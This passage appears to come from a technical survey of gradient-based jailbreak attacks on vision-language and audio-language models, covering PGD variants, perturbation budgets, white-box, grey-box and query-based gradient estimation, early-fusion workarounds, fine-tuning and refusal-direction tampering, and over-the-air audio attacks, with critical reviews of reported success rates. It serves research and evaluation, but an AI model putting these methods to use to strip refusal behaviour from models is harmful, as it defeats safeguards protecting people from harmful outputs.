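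Qi and colleagues ran attacks with and without an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The constrained attacks started from a photograph of a panda, and the unconstrained ones started from noise. Without a budget, the projection only clips pixels to their valid range.

An attacker may also control only part of the image. Bailey and colleagues considered an assistant that reads screenshots, where a stranger might control one image on a web page. They confined the attack to a single square patch but did not limit how much the pixels inside it could change. When the attack aimed to make the model output a fixed message, a 60 × 60 pixel patch in a known position, 7% of the image, succeeded on 95% of held-out instructions. When the position varied at random, reaching 98% required a patch covering 51% of the image.

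All these attacks rule certain images out. Mia and Amini (2025), in *JaiLIP*, made distant images costly instead. Their attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x^0_i)^2 + c \cdot \ell(x)$$

where the first term is the mean squared difference from the original image and $c$ sets how much the attack loss counts against it. With a penalty, no single value has a fixed limit, and a few large changes are acceptable if they lower the attack loss enough. The drawback is that $c$ has no meaning in terms of pixels. A budget of 16/255 describes the same restriction for every model, whereas the value of $c$ that Mia and Amini chose for one of their two VLMs was 100 times the value for the other.

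They also avoid clipping through a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts an unrestricted number $v_i$ for each colour value and sets $x_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(v_i) + 1)$. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every $v_i$ gives a valid colour. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) used the same function to enforce the budget in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*. They write the change to the image as $\varepsilon \tanh(z)$ and optimise $z$, so the change can never exceed $\varepsilon$. A projection can put a value exactly on its limit, as it did for two values in the toy example, whereas with $\tanh$ the value can only approach the limit, and its gradient shrinks as it gets closer.

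Neither of these attacks takes signed steps. Mia and Amini use Adam, and Rahmatullaev and colleagues use its variant AdamW. Both optimizers set the step for each value using a running record of its past gradients. Neither group presents its method as PGD. Bailey and colleagues use the name, but they report training their images by stochastic gradient descent, where a value with a larger gradient moves further. This is still PGD in the broad sense of gradient steps followed by projection, but it isn't the signed algorithm that Mądry and colleagues made standard. The name is even less informative for Carlini and colleagues' attack, because the budget was too large for the projection to matter.

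Schaeffer and colleagues complain that papers on image jailbreaks use different attacks and constraints, and that some describe their own methods incorrectly, errors that a reader can find only by checking the code. Two results labelled "PGD" may therefore differ in the update step, the allowed perturbations and the starting image, and any of these could explain a difference in success.

### When a visible change matters

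Mądry and colleagues intended the permitted set to capture perceptual similarity, so that an attacked photograph would still look the same. An attacker needs this only if the image has to deceive someone. A malicious user has nobody to deceive, so Bailey and colleagues call the unconstrained case the most relevant one for jailbreaks. They also tested jailbreaks under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, following earlier advice on evaluating robustness. Carlini and colleagues say they had no inherent reason to keep the distortion small and reported it to show how easy the attack is.

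A third party who plants an image may need a perturbation budget, for instance to trick a person into passing the image to a VLM, as Bailey and colleagues describe. Even then, the budget matters only if a person looks at the image. When software loads it automatically, a strange appearance may be only a minor disadvantage to the attacker.

In jailbreak research, the budget is mainly a measure of attack strength. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), which tests VLMs built on vision encoders trained to resist adversarial images, sets it at 128/255 for jailbreaks. At that budget, a colour value in the middle of the range can become almost anything, and the altered image would rarely be mistaken for the original photograph. Such a large budget tests whether the defence holds against a strong attack. Budgets meant to hide the change are far smaller, such as the 1/255 and 4/255 that Schlarmann and Hein used.

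Some papers call their images imperceptible on thin evidence. Mia and Amini do so for JaiLIP. On SSIM, where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.474, between PGD images at 16/255 (0.598) and 32/255 (0.313). On LPIPS, where lower means more similar, they scored 0.628, much closer to PGD at 32/255 (0.660) than at 16/255 (0.478). Mia and Amini acknowledge that PGD noise grows more noticeable over this range, so by their own figures JaiLIP's changes are visible. Rahmatullaev and colleagues also list their attack as imperceptible, with limits from 0.1 to 0.5 on changes to colour values that they clip to between −1 and 1. The upper limit is a quarter of that range.

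### Rounding to whole colour levels

The optimiser produces fractional pixel values, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each value to the nearest of 256 levels. This changes a value by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original picture came from such a file and the budget is a whole number of levels, rounding can't push the image outside the budget. With a budget of 1/255, each saved value can only stay the same or move one level up or down.

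Rounding did not stop Bailey and colleagues' attacks, but it can make others fail. Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that small changes to the optimised image strongly affected the model's output, and that saving and reloading the file could break the attack. They had to change the optimisation so that the image would tolerate these changes.

Under the linear model, rounding should barely matter, because rounding errors have no particular relation to the gradient. In the example with 150,528 inputs, they would mostly cancel and move the score by less than 0.001. Rounding sometimes does matter, which suggests that an optimised image can sit at what Hao and colleagues would call a sharp minimum. Optimising over many prompts may also reduce this sensitivity. Rahmatullaev and colleagues noticed it in their first experiments, which fitted an image to one prompt on one model, whereas Bailey and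 colleagues fitted each image to a large collection of prompts, which may have made it depend less on exact values.

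## What white-box access requires, and what is possible with less

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Only an attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and architecture, can compute it exactly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, and researchers use the term loosely. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong et al., 2025) applies it to an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the weights. Papers that attack a VLM through a single part, such as the vision encoder, apply it to an attacker who has that part's weights. The second meaning is more useful for gradient attacks, because an attacker can't compute a gradient from the architecture alone.

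### What the gradient needs

The first requirement is the weights of every component. For LLaVA, with its encoder $g$, projection matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and visual tokens $\mathbf{H}_v$, the gradient is a product of three factors:

$$\nabla_x \ell = J_g(x)^{\top} \, \mathbf{W}^{\top} \, \nabla_{\mathbf{H}_v} \ell$$

$J_g(x)$ describes how each feature changes with each pixel, and computing it requires the encoder's weights. The second factor requires the projector's weights, and the third requires the language model's. An attacker who lacks any of these three sets of weights cannot compute the product.

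The second requirement is a differentiable path through preprocessing. Software typically resizes an uploaded picture and rescales its colours before the encoder receives it. Gradients pass through both operations if the attacker includes them in the calculation. An attacker who leaves them out optimises a different image from the one the encoder receives. The difference can matter a good deal, since Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that just saving and reloading a file could break their attack.

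The attacker also needs the prompt format. Chat models expect a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and a product may add instructions that the user never sees. The loss depends on this whole sequence, so an image optimised with the wrong template may not work with the real one. Optimising over many prompts makes an image less dependent on the user's wording, but it doesn't guarantee that the image will work when there are hidden instructions.

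The last requirement is memory, because the backward pass reuses intermediate results that the forward pass must store. *Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024) measured 22 GB for a white-box attack on a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and 39 GB for one with 13 billion. Forward passes alone took 15 GB and 25 GB. A version of MiniGPT-4 with 70 billion parameters did not fit on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An attacker can spread a model over several processors, so the obstacle is mostly the cost of hardware.

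A commercial API withholds the weights, and usually the exact preprocessing and any hidden instructions. Memory is no longer a problem, because the provider runs the model. Some APIs return the probabilities of a few likely tokens along with the text, and Chen and colleagues note that others return no probabilities.

### Early-fusion models, where the path breaks

An attacker who has all of a model's weights can still lack a usable gradient. This happens with early-fusion models, which turn images and text into tokens from a shared vocabulary and train on both from the start. Chameleon, an open early-fusion family from Meta, encodes an image as 1,024 vectors and replaces each with a discrete image token. A tiny change to a pixel usually changes none of the tokens, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. A larger change switches a token and makes the loss jump. Attacking the image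 therefore becomes much the same problem as searching for text tokens.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got round this by training a small network to approximate the tokenisation step with a continuous function, through which they computed gradients. Earlier work on image classifiers had shown that even a rough approximation of a discrete step can guide an attack. Rando and colleagues tried two versions: one feeds the language model a vector in place of a token's embedding, and the other feeds it a weighted mixture of image tokens. Their update uses the gradient's sign, as PGD does, but they set no perturbation budget and so did not need PGD's projection step.

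One experiment measured jailbreaking with JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judges. A single image, optimised on 10 requests, made the smaller Chameleon model give harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 other requests, compared with 2.5% with no attack. GCG, a text attack, reached 50.0% when optimised on the same 10 requests. When the attacks were optimised separately for each request, images succeeded 71.3% of the time and GCG 63.8%.

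The headline figure of 72.5% probably applies only to a model that the attacker has altered. The image behind it was made with the stand-in that bypasses tokens altogether, and such images seem to work only while that stand-in is in place. In the experiments with one image per request, they succeeded on 70.0% of requests with the stand-in and on none when Chameleon tokenised the images normally. The same change cut the success rate of images made with the other stand-in from 71.3% to 47.5%, so 47.5% is a better guide to what an image file can do to Chameleon as released.

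Rando and colleagues also compared how much computation the two attacks needed. A successful image took around 100 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass over the 1,024 image tokens. GCG took about as many steps and changed only 20 tokens, but it ran 512 forward passes per step to test candidate replacements. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, they estimated 400,000 units of work for the image attack and 1,060,000 for the text attack, or about 2.7 times as much. They did not count the computation for training the stand-in, and they had not tuned either method for efficiency. Qi and colleagues found a larger advantage for the image attack on MiniGPT-4, a factor of twelve, though the two groups used different text attacks.

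Tokenising images therefore makes a gradient attack harder but does not prevent it. It is uncertain how far this holds for other early-fusion models, partly because Chameleon was the only open family of this kind when the researchers tested it. Chameleon also often refused harmless requests, so its refusals may not be typical.

### Attacking only the encoder

Only the last of the three factors in the gradient requires the language model. An attacker can avoid using the language model by defining a loss on the visual tokens.

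In *Con Instruction*, Geng, Tran and colleagues (2025) used the vision encoder, the projector and the table of word embeddings to optimise an image until some of its visual tokens resembled the embeddings of a harmful instruction. The target was therefore a request rather than a response. If the attack works, the model reads the instruction from the image, in a form that text-based refusal training may not cover.

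The attack's success suggests that an attacker can get close enough despite the modality gap, which had made a similar attempt by Bagdasaryan and colleagues fail. But the success rate depends heavily on how closeness is measured. On the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded on 27.5% of AdvBench requests with the researchers' preferred measure and on less than 3% with either of two simpler ones.

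The larger 13-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable. With no accompanying text, the images succeeded on 74.2% of AdvBench and 62.8% of SafeBench, a set of 500 harmful questions. Adding a generic text that contained no harmful request raised the rates to 81.3% and 86.6%. The generic text alone does not explain these results, since combining it with the AdvBench requests in plain words succeeded only 21.2% of the time.

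These jailbreak rates come from a generous count. Geng and colleagues sampled five answers per request and counted the request as a success if any answer was harmful. If each answer independently had a one-in-four chance of being harmful, about three in four requests would count as successes.

They also ran Qi and colleagues' white-box attack on the larger LLaVA model, and it succeeded on only 35.0% of AdvBench. Qi and colleagues' method uses one image for every request, while the grey-box attack makes a new image for each, so the comparison doesn't show that less access gives better results. The attack from *Jailbreak in Pieces*, also grey-box, reached at most 42.7% in the same test.

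An encoder-only attack should take less compute than an attack on the full model. Geng and colleagues say that theirs does, but they support this with an argument about gradient computation rather than measurements. In the four open VLMs that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the vision encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, which gives an idea of the possible saving. The share is smaller when the same encoder is paired with a larger language model.

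Zini and colleagues tested whether an altered photograph makes the model describe the wrong thing, such as an ambulance instead of a tank, so their success rates are not jailbreak rates. Attacks that only had to make the description wrong succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. When the description had to match a chosen second photograph, the success rate was between 1.6% and 47%, depending on the model and the perturbation budget. A jailbreak through the encoder is more like the second task, because the attacker has to convey particular content and not just destroy what was there.

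How realistic grey-box access is depends on which parts of the model the attack needs. Many VLMs reuse public encoders such as CLIP, so an outsider may have a product's encoder without its other weights. The attack of Geng and colleagues also needs the projector and the embedding table, which are specific to the VLM and its language model, and a developer who publishes those has usually published the rest of the model too.

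### Estimating the gradient from queries

Without any weights, an attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and seeing how the loss responds. The simplest version evaluates the loss twice:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\ell(x + \lambda u) - \ell(x - \lambda u)}{2\lambda} \, u$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, with one entry for each colour value, and $\lambda$ is a small number. If moving along $u$ raises the loss, the attacker steps the other way, which requires no backward pass.

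Averaged over many random directions, the estimate points the same way as the true gradient, but an estimate from a single direction can be badly off. In the earlier example with three inputs and weights $(4, -6, 2)$, raising all three inputs by 0.01 changes the score by 0.04, −0.06 and 0.02, which add up to zero. Lowering all three also leaves the score unchanged, so the estimate is zero although the true gradient is large. The direction $(1, -1, 1)$ would instead raise the score by 0.12, and the opposite direction would lower it by 0.12. Each pair of queries tests only one direction, even in an image with 150,528 values. Chen and colleagues reduced the noise by altering one small patch at a time, about 2% of the image.

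Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, combined such estimates with PGD's signed step and projection. They needed 50,000 iterations where the white-box attack of Qi and colleagues needed 5,000. They compared the costs of the two on three open models:

| Model | White-box memory | White-box time | Query-based memory | Query-based time |
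|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32 GB | 9 hours | 16 GB | 55 hours |
| LLaVA | 62 GB | 6 hours | 30 GB | 48 hours |
| InstructBLIP | 38 GB | 3 hours | 29 GB | 22 hours |

The paper's text gives 5 hours for the query-based attack on MiniGPT-4, but its table gives 55, which is much more consistent with the results for the other two models. Using the table's figure, the query-based attack is six to eight times slower than the white-box attack and uses between half and three quarters of the memory. The memory saving helps only people who run the model on their own hardware. Over an API, the constraint is the number of queries, which would run to tens of thousands for one image.

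Guan and colleagues fitted one image per model, tried it on 100 held-out AdvBench requests and judged the answers by hand. Without additional system instructions, the images jailbroke InstructBLIP on 83% of requests, LLaVA on 73% and MiniGPT-4 on 60%. Chen and colleagues fitted an image to each request and used GPT-4 as the judge. They report jailbreak success rates of 95% on MiniGPT-4, 90% on LLaVA-1.5 and 88% on INF-MLLM1, compared with 93%, 91% and 86% for a white-box attack.

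Estimated gradients have done surprisingly well against exact ones, partly because the comparison was weak. When Chen and colleagues gave the white-box attack the same patch-by-patch updates as their query-based attack, the white-box attack did better. Guan and colleagues also report that their query-based attack nearly matched the white-box attack on MiniGPT-4 when neither had a perturbation budget. But their white-box figures for disinformation and violence are the same as those Qi and colleagues obtained from human judges, while GPT-4o judged the results for their own images, so the comparison probably mixes judges. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, where automatic classifiers scored both attacks, the white-box attack was stronger on MiniGPT-4, with 66.0% toxic continuations against 54.1%. Without a budget, though, the query-based attack did better on the other two models.

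Both attacks need token probabilities to compute the loss, so neither works against a service that returns only text. Guan and colleagues describe their method as relying only on inputs and outputs, which is true only if probabilities count as output. Chen and colleagues say more explicitly that their method can't directly attack a product's web version or an API that returns no probabilities. They report that it raised the success rate on one commercial model that reveals some probability information, and conclude that providers should weigh the value of revealing probabilities against the risk. To use gradients against a text-only service, an attacker has to optimise the image on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers.

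### Fine-tuning as the easier route for open weights

For a malicious user who has downloaded a model's weights, fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance is usually simpler than optimising an image. The fine-tuned model may then answer harmful requests with no special input.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared input attacks with attacks that modify the model, using text-only models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology knowledge and nine ready-made variants, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Five attacks, including GCG and human-written prompts, changed only the input, and six changed the model's weights or internal activations. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the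 suppressed knowledge as the best input attack did. Fine-tuning needed at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples. It also tended to beat input attacks on the refusal-trained models, though nine models are too few for a firm conclusion.

The comparison doesn't include images, and image attacks are often stronger than text attacks, so the gap might be smaller for VLMs. The nearest evidence comes from Rando and colleagues. They also tried finding the direction in Chameleon's activations associated with refusal and subtracting it while the model runs. This elicited harmful answers to 81.3% of requests, more than the best image did, and needed no optimised input. The method is not fine-tuning, but it requires the same control over the model.

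An adversarial image gives someone who can run and change the model little they couldn't get more reliably by other means. The image matters when the attacker knows the weights but someone else runs the model. Geng and colleagues point out that many services are built on open models. A user of such a service can optimise an image at home but cannot fine-tune the provider's copy. A third party who plants an image for someone else's assistant to load cannot change the model either. Both attackers need the deployed model to process the image exactly as the released version does, so the drop from 71.3% to 47.5% on Chameleon is especially relevant to them.

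### Why developers and auditors use white-box attacks

Developers hold the weights of their own models, and auditors may receive them. Their purpose is to find out how badly the model can behave. Let $h(x)$ be the harmfulness of the model's response to an input $x$, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that an evaluator has tried. Then

$$\max_{x \in S} h(x) \;\leq\; \max_{x} h(x)$$

so any test that only sends inputs gives a lower bound on the worst case. Che and colleagues make this point about current evaluations, which mostly consist of searching for bad prompts. A gradient attack searches far more efficiently than guessing does, so it tends to raise the lower bound. It is still a lower bound, and a failed attack may only mean that the optimiser was poor, as Carlini and colleagues showed for text attacks on GPT-2.

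Che and colleagues tested one model that shows how misleading a low bound can be. The original model answered 70% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. After training with a method called RepNoise to remove that knowledge, it answered 29%. The best input attack raised this only to 30%, which would suggest that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 65%.

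Their proposal follows the safety engineering rule of testing a structure under heavier loads than it will bear in use. Tampering gives the evaluator more power than any user of a closed model has, so a model that withstands it probably withstands input attacks too. They checked this against a private input attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models, so the method gives a cautious estimate but not a guaranteed upper bound.

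Evaluators of open models have a more direct reason to test for tampering, since anyone can do it once the weights are public. Che and colleagues say that Meta reportedly did not test for it before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open models, fine-tunes them on harmful or harmless data. The harmless data imitates a user who weakens the refusals by accident. The toolkit also includes attacks on a model's internal representations.

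An image encoder and projector can produce only some of the embedding vectors that the language model could receive. An evaluator who changes those vectors directly can reach everything an image could produce and more. In principle, the best attack on the embeddings is therefore at least as strong as the best image, although an imperfect optimiser may not find it.

A successful white-box test on a closed model shows that a harmful input exists. It does not show that outsiders can repeat the test, because they lack the gradient, but someone might later find such an input through queries, a surrogate model or leaked weights. Che and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't yet clear how such results should translate into recommendations, and a developer still has to judge how likely each route is.

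## Attacks through audio

Gradient attacks also work on language models that accept sound. Bagdasaryan and colleagues optimised audio clips as well as images in 2023, and later groups applied PGD and closely related methods to speech. The update is almost the same as for images, but the input passes through an extra stage before it reaches the language model, and whether a perturbation counts as small depends on what a person hears.

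### How a model takes in speech

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers, called samples, that track air pressure over time. Speech models usually work with 16,000 samples per second, so about nine seconds of speech contain as many values as a color image of 224 × 224 pixels.

Most models first turn the waveform into a spectrogram, which gives the energy at each frequency in short, overlapping slices of the recording. The usual version, the log-mel spectrogram, groups frequencies into bands that are narrower at low pitches, roughly as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. An audio encoder turns the spectrogram into feature vectors, which the language model receives in the same form as word embeddings. Many models use the encoder from Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) uses the same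 formula for the probability of an answer as for a VLM, a product of next-token probabilities, with the encoded sound in place of the image.

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song et al., 2025) distinguishes three designs of voice assistant. A cascaded system transcribes the speech and passes the text to an ordinary language model, so an attacker has to get harmful text through the transcription. A continuous model, such as Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni, passes the encoder's feature vectors to the language model without transcribing them and is the natural target for PGD. A discrete model, such as SpeechGPT, converts the sound into tokens from a fixed list, which interrupts the gradient just as Chameleon's image tokens do.

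### PGD on a waveform

Djanibekov and colleagues give the audio form of the update as

$$a_{i+1} = \Pi_{a,\epsilon}\Big\{a_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_a L(F(a_i + \delta),\, y^{\mathrm{adv}})\big)\Big\}$$

where $a_i$ is the waveform after $i$ steps, $F$ the model, $y^{\mathrm{adv}}$ the target response and $\delta$ the added noise. The projection keeps every sample within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The plus sign looks like a slip. They define $L$ as the cross-entropy, so adding the gradient's sign would make the target less likely, and an attack that works must subtract it. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) describes the same scheme, a clipped step applied to the whole waveform at once, as typical of gradient attacks on audio.

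The gradient has to pass through the spectrogram. If $m(a)$ is the spectrogram of the waveform, then

$$\nabla_a \ell = J_m(a)^{\top} \, \nabla_m \ell$$

where $J_m(a)$ describes how each spectrogram entry changes with each sample. The mathematics is differentiable, but the software often isn't. According to *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models* (2026), many audio feature extractors have unusable gradients or run in numerical code that doesn't track them. The researchers avoided models with the first problem and rewrote the code to fix the second. An attacker with all the weights may therefore still have some engineering to do. A failed attack on such a model can also reflect a broken gradient rather than a robust model.

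Chen, Song and colleagues replace the projection with a change of variables, much as Rahmatullaev and colleagues did for images. When the attacker controls the whole recording, the optimiser adjusts an unrestricted $z = \mathrm{artanh}(\delta)$, and the model receives

$$\mathrm{clip}\big(x^0 + \epsilon \tanh(z),\, -1,\, 1\big)$$

where $x^0$ is the original recording. The $\tanh$ enforces the budget, and the clipping only keeps the sound valid. They update $z$ with Adam, so their attack shares PGD's objective and gradient but has neither its signed step nor its projection onto the budget.

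### Budgets judged by ear

Waveform values usually run from −1 to 1, twice as wide a range as image budgets use, so the same $\epsilon$ is half as large relative to the range. Published budgets vary widely. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, allow 0.01, which is 40 decibels below the loudest possible signal. Djanibekov and colleagues allow 0.05, or 26 decibels below. Chen, Song and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1 for attacks on single requests, so the perturbation can be as loud as any recording.

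Even a fixed perturbation budget is a poor guide to what a person hears. Noise that loud speech would cover can be obvious in a pause, and hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others. Researchers who attacked speech recognisers in 2019 used models of hearing to place the noise where listeners would miss it. AdvWave-P, the attack that Chen, Kim and colleagues study, limits only how much each sample of the waveform can change.

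Djanibekov and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible but ran no listening test. When they transcribed the attacked recordings with Whisper, it got between 6.0% and 16.7% of words wrong, depending on the type of request. Random noise of about twice the permitted amplitude caused errors in only 0.3% to 4.0% of words, so optimised noise interferes with speech recognition far more than its amplitude suggests. The words Whisper got wrong were disproportionately the sensitive ones. Because both attacked models use Whisper's encoder, some "jailbroken" answers may be responses to a misheard, harmless request.

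In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on human listeners. The attack adds a perturbation, with a budget of 0.2, to a recording of an ordinary question about the weather. The researchers asked six listeners whether the clips sounded like that question, and every answer was yes. Because they told the listeners the question in advance and did not ask about noise, the test shows that the words remained recognisable but not whether the perturbation was audible. A computed intelligibility score, where 1 is best, was 0.696 at this budget and 0.591 at a budget of 0.5.

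Chen, Song and colleagues asked 30 people whether a clip contained an instruction and whether that instruction was harmful. Listeners judged 83% of the attack clips built on spoken harmful requests to be harmful. They heard no instruction in 90% of the clips built on music or sound effects. This test measures how well a clip conceals its purpose, so a clip could do well even if it sounded distorted.

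### What the attacks achieved

Djanibekov and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni with 246 requests from AdvBench, spoken by three synthetic voices, and allowed up to 1,000 optimisation steps per recording. Averaged over the voices, 79.47% of attacks succeeded on Qwen2-Audio and 91.69% on LLaMA-Omni. Neither unmodified speech nor speech with random noise ever succeeded, so the optimisation caused the effect.

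The test for success was lenient, though. The judge was a word list that checked for openings such as "Sure" and for the absence of stock refusals, and answers that complied before refusing also counted. One answer presented as a successful jailbreak opens by agreeing to promote drug use and then summarises *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers also scored harmfulness with a separate model, but their account of the results is inconsistent. They write that LLaMA-Omni's answers were less harmful than Qwen2-Audio's, whereas the scores in their table, read as they explain them, show the opposite.

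Chen, Song and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. They tried each attack ten times, because some models' answers vary, and excluded requests that succeeded without an attack. On Qwen2-Audio, 83.6% of attempts succeeded, and 90.0% of requests succeeded at least once. They also fitted a single perturbation to many requests, with a budget of 0.02, and reported success rates of at least 73% on unseen prompts for the older Qwen-Audio.

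Chen, Song and colleagues also report success rates close to 100% on every model tested, but for a different attack. The attacker plays a sound after an honest user's question, and the attack succeeds if the model replies with one fixed, rude refusal. This is a third-party attack of the kind Bailey and colleagues studied with images, and the output contains no harmful information. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that a fixed phrase is easier to optimise for and that safety training rarely covers it. The attack also worked through a loudspeaker and microphone once they had simulated room echoes during optimisation. At one metre it succeeded at least once for 94% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model, and at three metres for 30% to 70%.

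Earlier attacks mostly aimed at a formulaic opening, but the attack by Dingeto and colleagues first searches for a harmful answer in the model's own words. At each step the model produces six answers to a perturbed spectrogram, and another language model scores how far each one helps with the harmful request. The loss gives more weight to the better-scoring answers, and an Adam step followed by clipping updates the spectrogram to make them more likely. A second stage then optimises a real waveform, a spoken question about the weather, to make the model output the best answer from the first stage. This stage is needed because an arbitrary spectrogram may not correspond to any playable recording.

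A malicious user needs only the first stage, since it already produces the harmful text. The second stage matters to an attacker who wants that text to appear on someone else's device.

The researchers tested five open models on 23 AdvBench requests and 100 from JailbreakBench, and the results depended heavily on the judge. They used StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, a text classifier, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The average success rate on JailbreakBench was 46.4% according to StrongREJECT, 59.0% according to the text classifier and 74.8% according to Llama Guard. For one model, Phi-4-Multimodal, the first stage found a sufficiently harmful answer for only 40% of these requests, yet Llama Guard flagged 73% of the final outputs as unsafe. Some of those outputs were presumably weaker than the answers the researchers were looking for.

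A larger perturbation budget did not increase the attack's success rate on the smallest Qwen model. On the AdvBench requests, the rate as scored by StrongREJECT was 87.0% at a budget of 0.2, 65.2% at 0.3 and 82.6% at 0.5. A larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the drop must come from the optimiser or from chance. With 23 requests, a single answer changes the rate by more than four points.

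| Study | Model | Requests | Budget | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djanibekov and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 246 | 0.05 | Word list | 79.5% |
| Chen, Song and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 1 | Harm classifier | 83.6% of attempts |
| Dingeto and colleagues | Five open models | 100 (JailbreakBench) | 0.2 | StrongREJECT | 46.4% |
| Chen, Kim and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | 520 | 0.01 | GPT-4o-mini | 76.7% |

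Three of these studies report fairly similar results on Qwen2-Audio but not on LLaMA-Omni. On LLaMA-Omni, Djanibekov and colleagues report a success rate of 0% before the attack and 91.69% after it. Chen, Kim and colleagues, who used a language model as judge, found that 41% of harmful requests succeeded unmodified and 61% succeeded with the attack. Chen, Song and colleagues reached at most 64.0%, even with ten attempts and almost no limit on loudness. The studies used different requests, voices and optimisers, but the choice of judge probably explains much of the gap.

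### Where in the signal and the network the effect lies

Some researchers have suggested that particular frequencies matter most. *GRM* (2026) confines a universal perturbation to the bands where the attack's gradient is large relative to the gradient of a speech-recognition loss, so that the model can still understand the recording. If the attack depended on a few bands, defenders would also know what to filter. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2-Audio by removing parts of finished AdvWave-P perturbations while leaving the speech untouched.

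The full attack raised the success rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 0.8% to 76.7%. This is probably an underestimate, because one researcher checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, and correcting for the errors gives about 87%. The researchers then split the perturbation into eight frequency bands. Removing the highest band cut success to 5.4%, and removing the lowest cut it to 24%. The effect of removing a band closely tracked its share of the perturbation's energy (a rank correlation of 0.95). When the researchers redrew the bands to contain equal energy, removing any one of them left success between 7% and 16%, which suggests that the attack is not concentrated in the highest frequencies.

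The effect is spread across the spectrum, and the parts depend on one another. Keeping only one frequency band of the original perturbation left almost no successful attacks. In a test on 50 requests, the attack succeeded 28% of the time with seven of the eight bands and 80% with all eight. Making the whole perturbation quieter, by as much energy as each band contained, left the success rate at 75% to 79%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because uniform scaling changes the perturbation much less than removing a band does.

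The attack does not need the whole spectrum if the perturbation is optimised under that restriction from the start. In a pilot with 20 requests, perturbations optimised within randomly chosen frequencies covering about half the spectrum succeeded 86% of the time on average, while those confined to one or two bands reached at most 40%. GRM's selection rule gave 75%, at the bottom of the range for random selections, but the pilot was too small to show whether the rule is worse than random selection, and it didn't test GRM's aim of preserving comprehension. In a finer division into 16 bands, removing one narrow band near 8,000 Hz left a success rate of 10%. This result remains unexplained, and the researchers had no matched control for it.

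The evidence about where in the network the jailbreak forms is weaker. Chen, Kim and colleagues measured at each layer how far removing each band shifted the language model's internal representation of the audio. Larger shifts went with a greater chance that the attack would fail, even after adjusting for each band's energy, and the association was stronger at layer 30 than at the projector's output. To test for causation, they ran the model on audio with a band removed and inserted the representation of the attacked audio at one layer. This restored the attack in 83% of cases at the projector's output and in none from layer 18 onwards. The result doesn't show that the jailbreak forms early, because by the later layers the rest of the sequence has already drawn on the audio with the band removed. The researchers tested only 12 requests, so they treat the result as null and leave the question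 open.

They also found that some attacks succeeded less often when run again. On 50 requests, success fell from 84% during optimisation to 32% in a fresh run with a budget of 0.005, and from 76% to 40% with a budget of 0.02. They have not identified the reason. Their perturbations also did not transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni in either direction. Chen, Song and colleagues had more varied results with other pairs of models, but at most 1.8% of attempts succeeded on Qwen2-Audio when they had optimised the audio on another model.

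### Audio attacks that use no gradients

Many published audio jailbreaks don't use gradients to alter the sound, so their success rates don't measure how well PGD works. Chen, Song and colleagues list three that rely on text-to-speech software. VoiceJailbreak wraps a request in a spoken fictional story, Unveiling reads existing text jailbreaks aloud, and Multi-AudioJail varies the language and acoustics of the speech. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) also relies on narrative wording and spoken delivery. It reports higher success than AdvWave, a gradient-based attack, on one open model and two commercial services, but this is evidence about persuasion rather than PGD.

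*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) divides attacks on the signal itself into perturbations optimised against a model and ordinary audio processing applied without adversarial optimisation. It notes that the second kind can also weaken safety behaviour. Changing how a recording sounds may therefore be enough to produce some harmful answers, so tests of optimised attacks need a control such as the random noise in SPIRIT.

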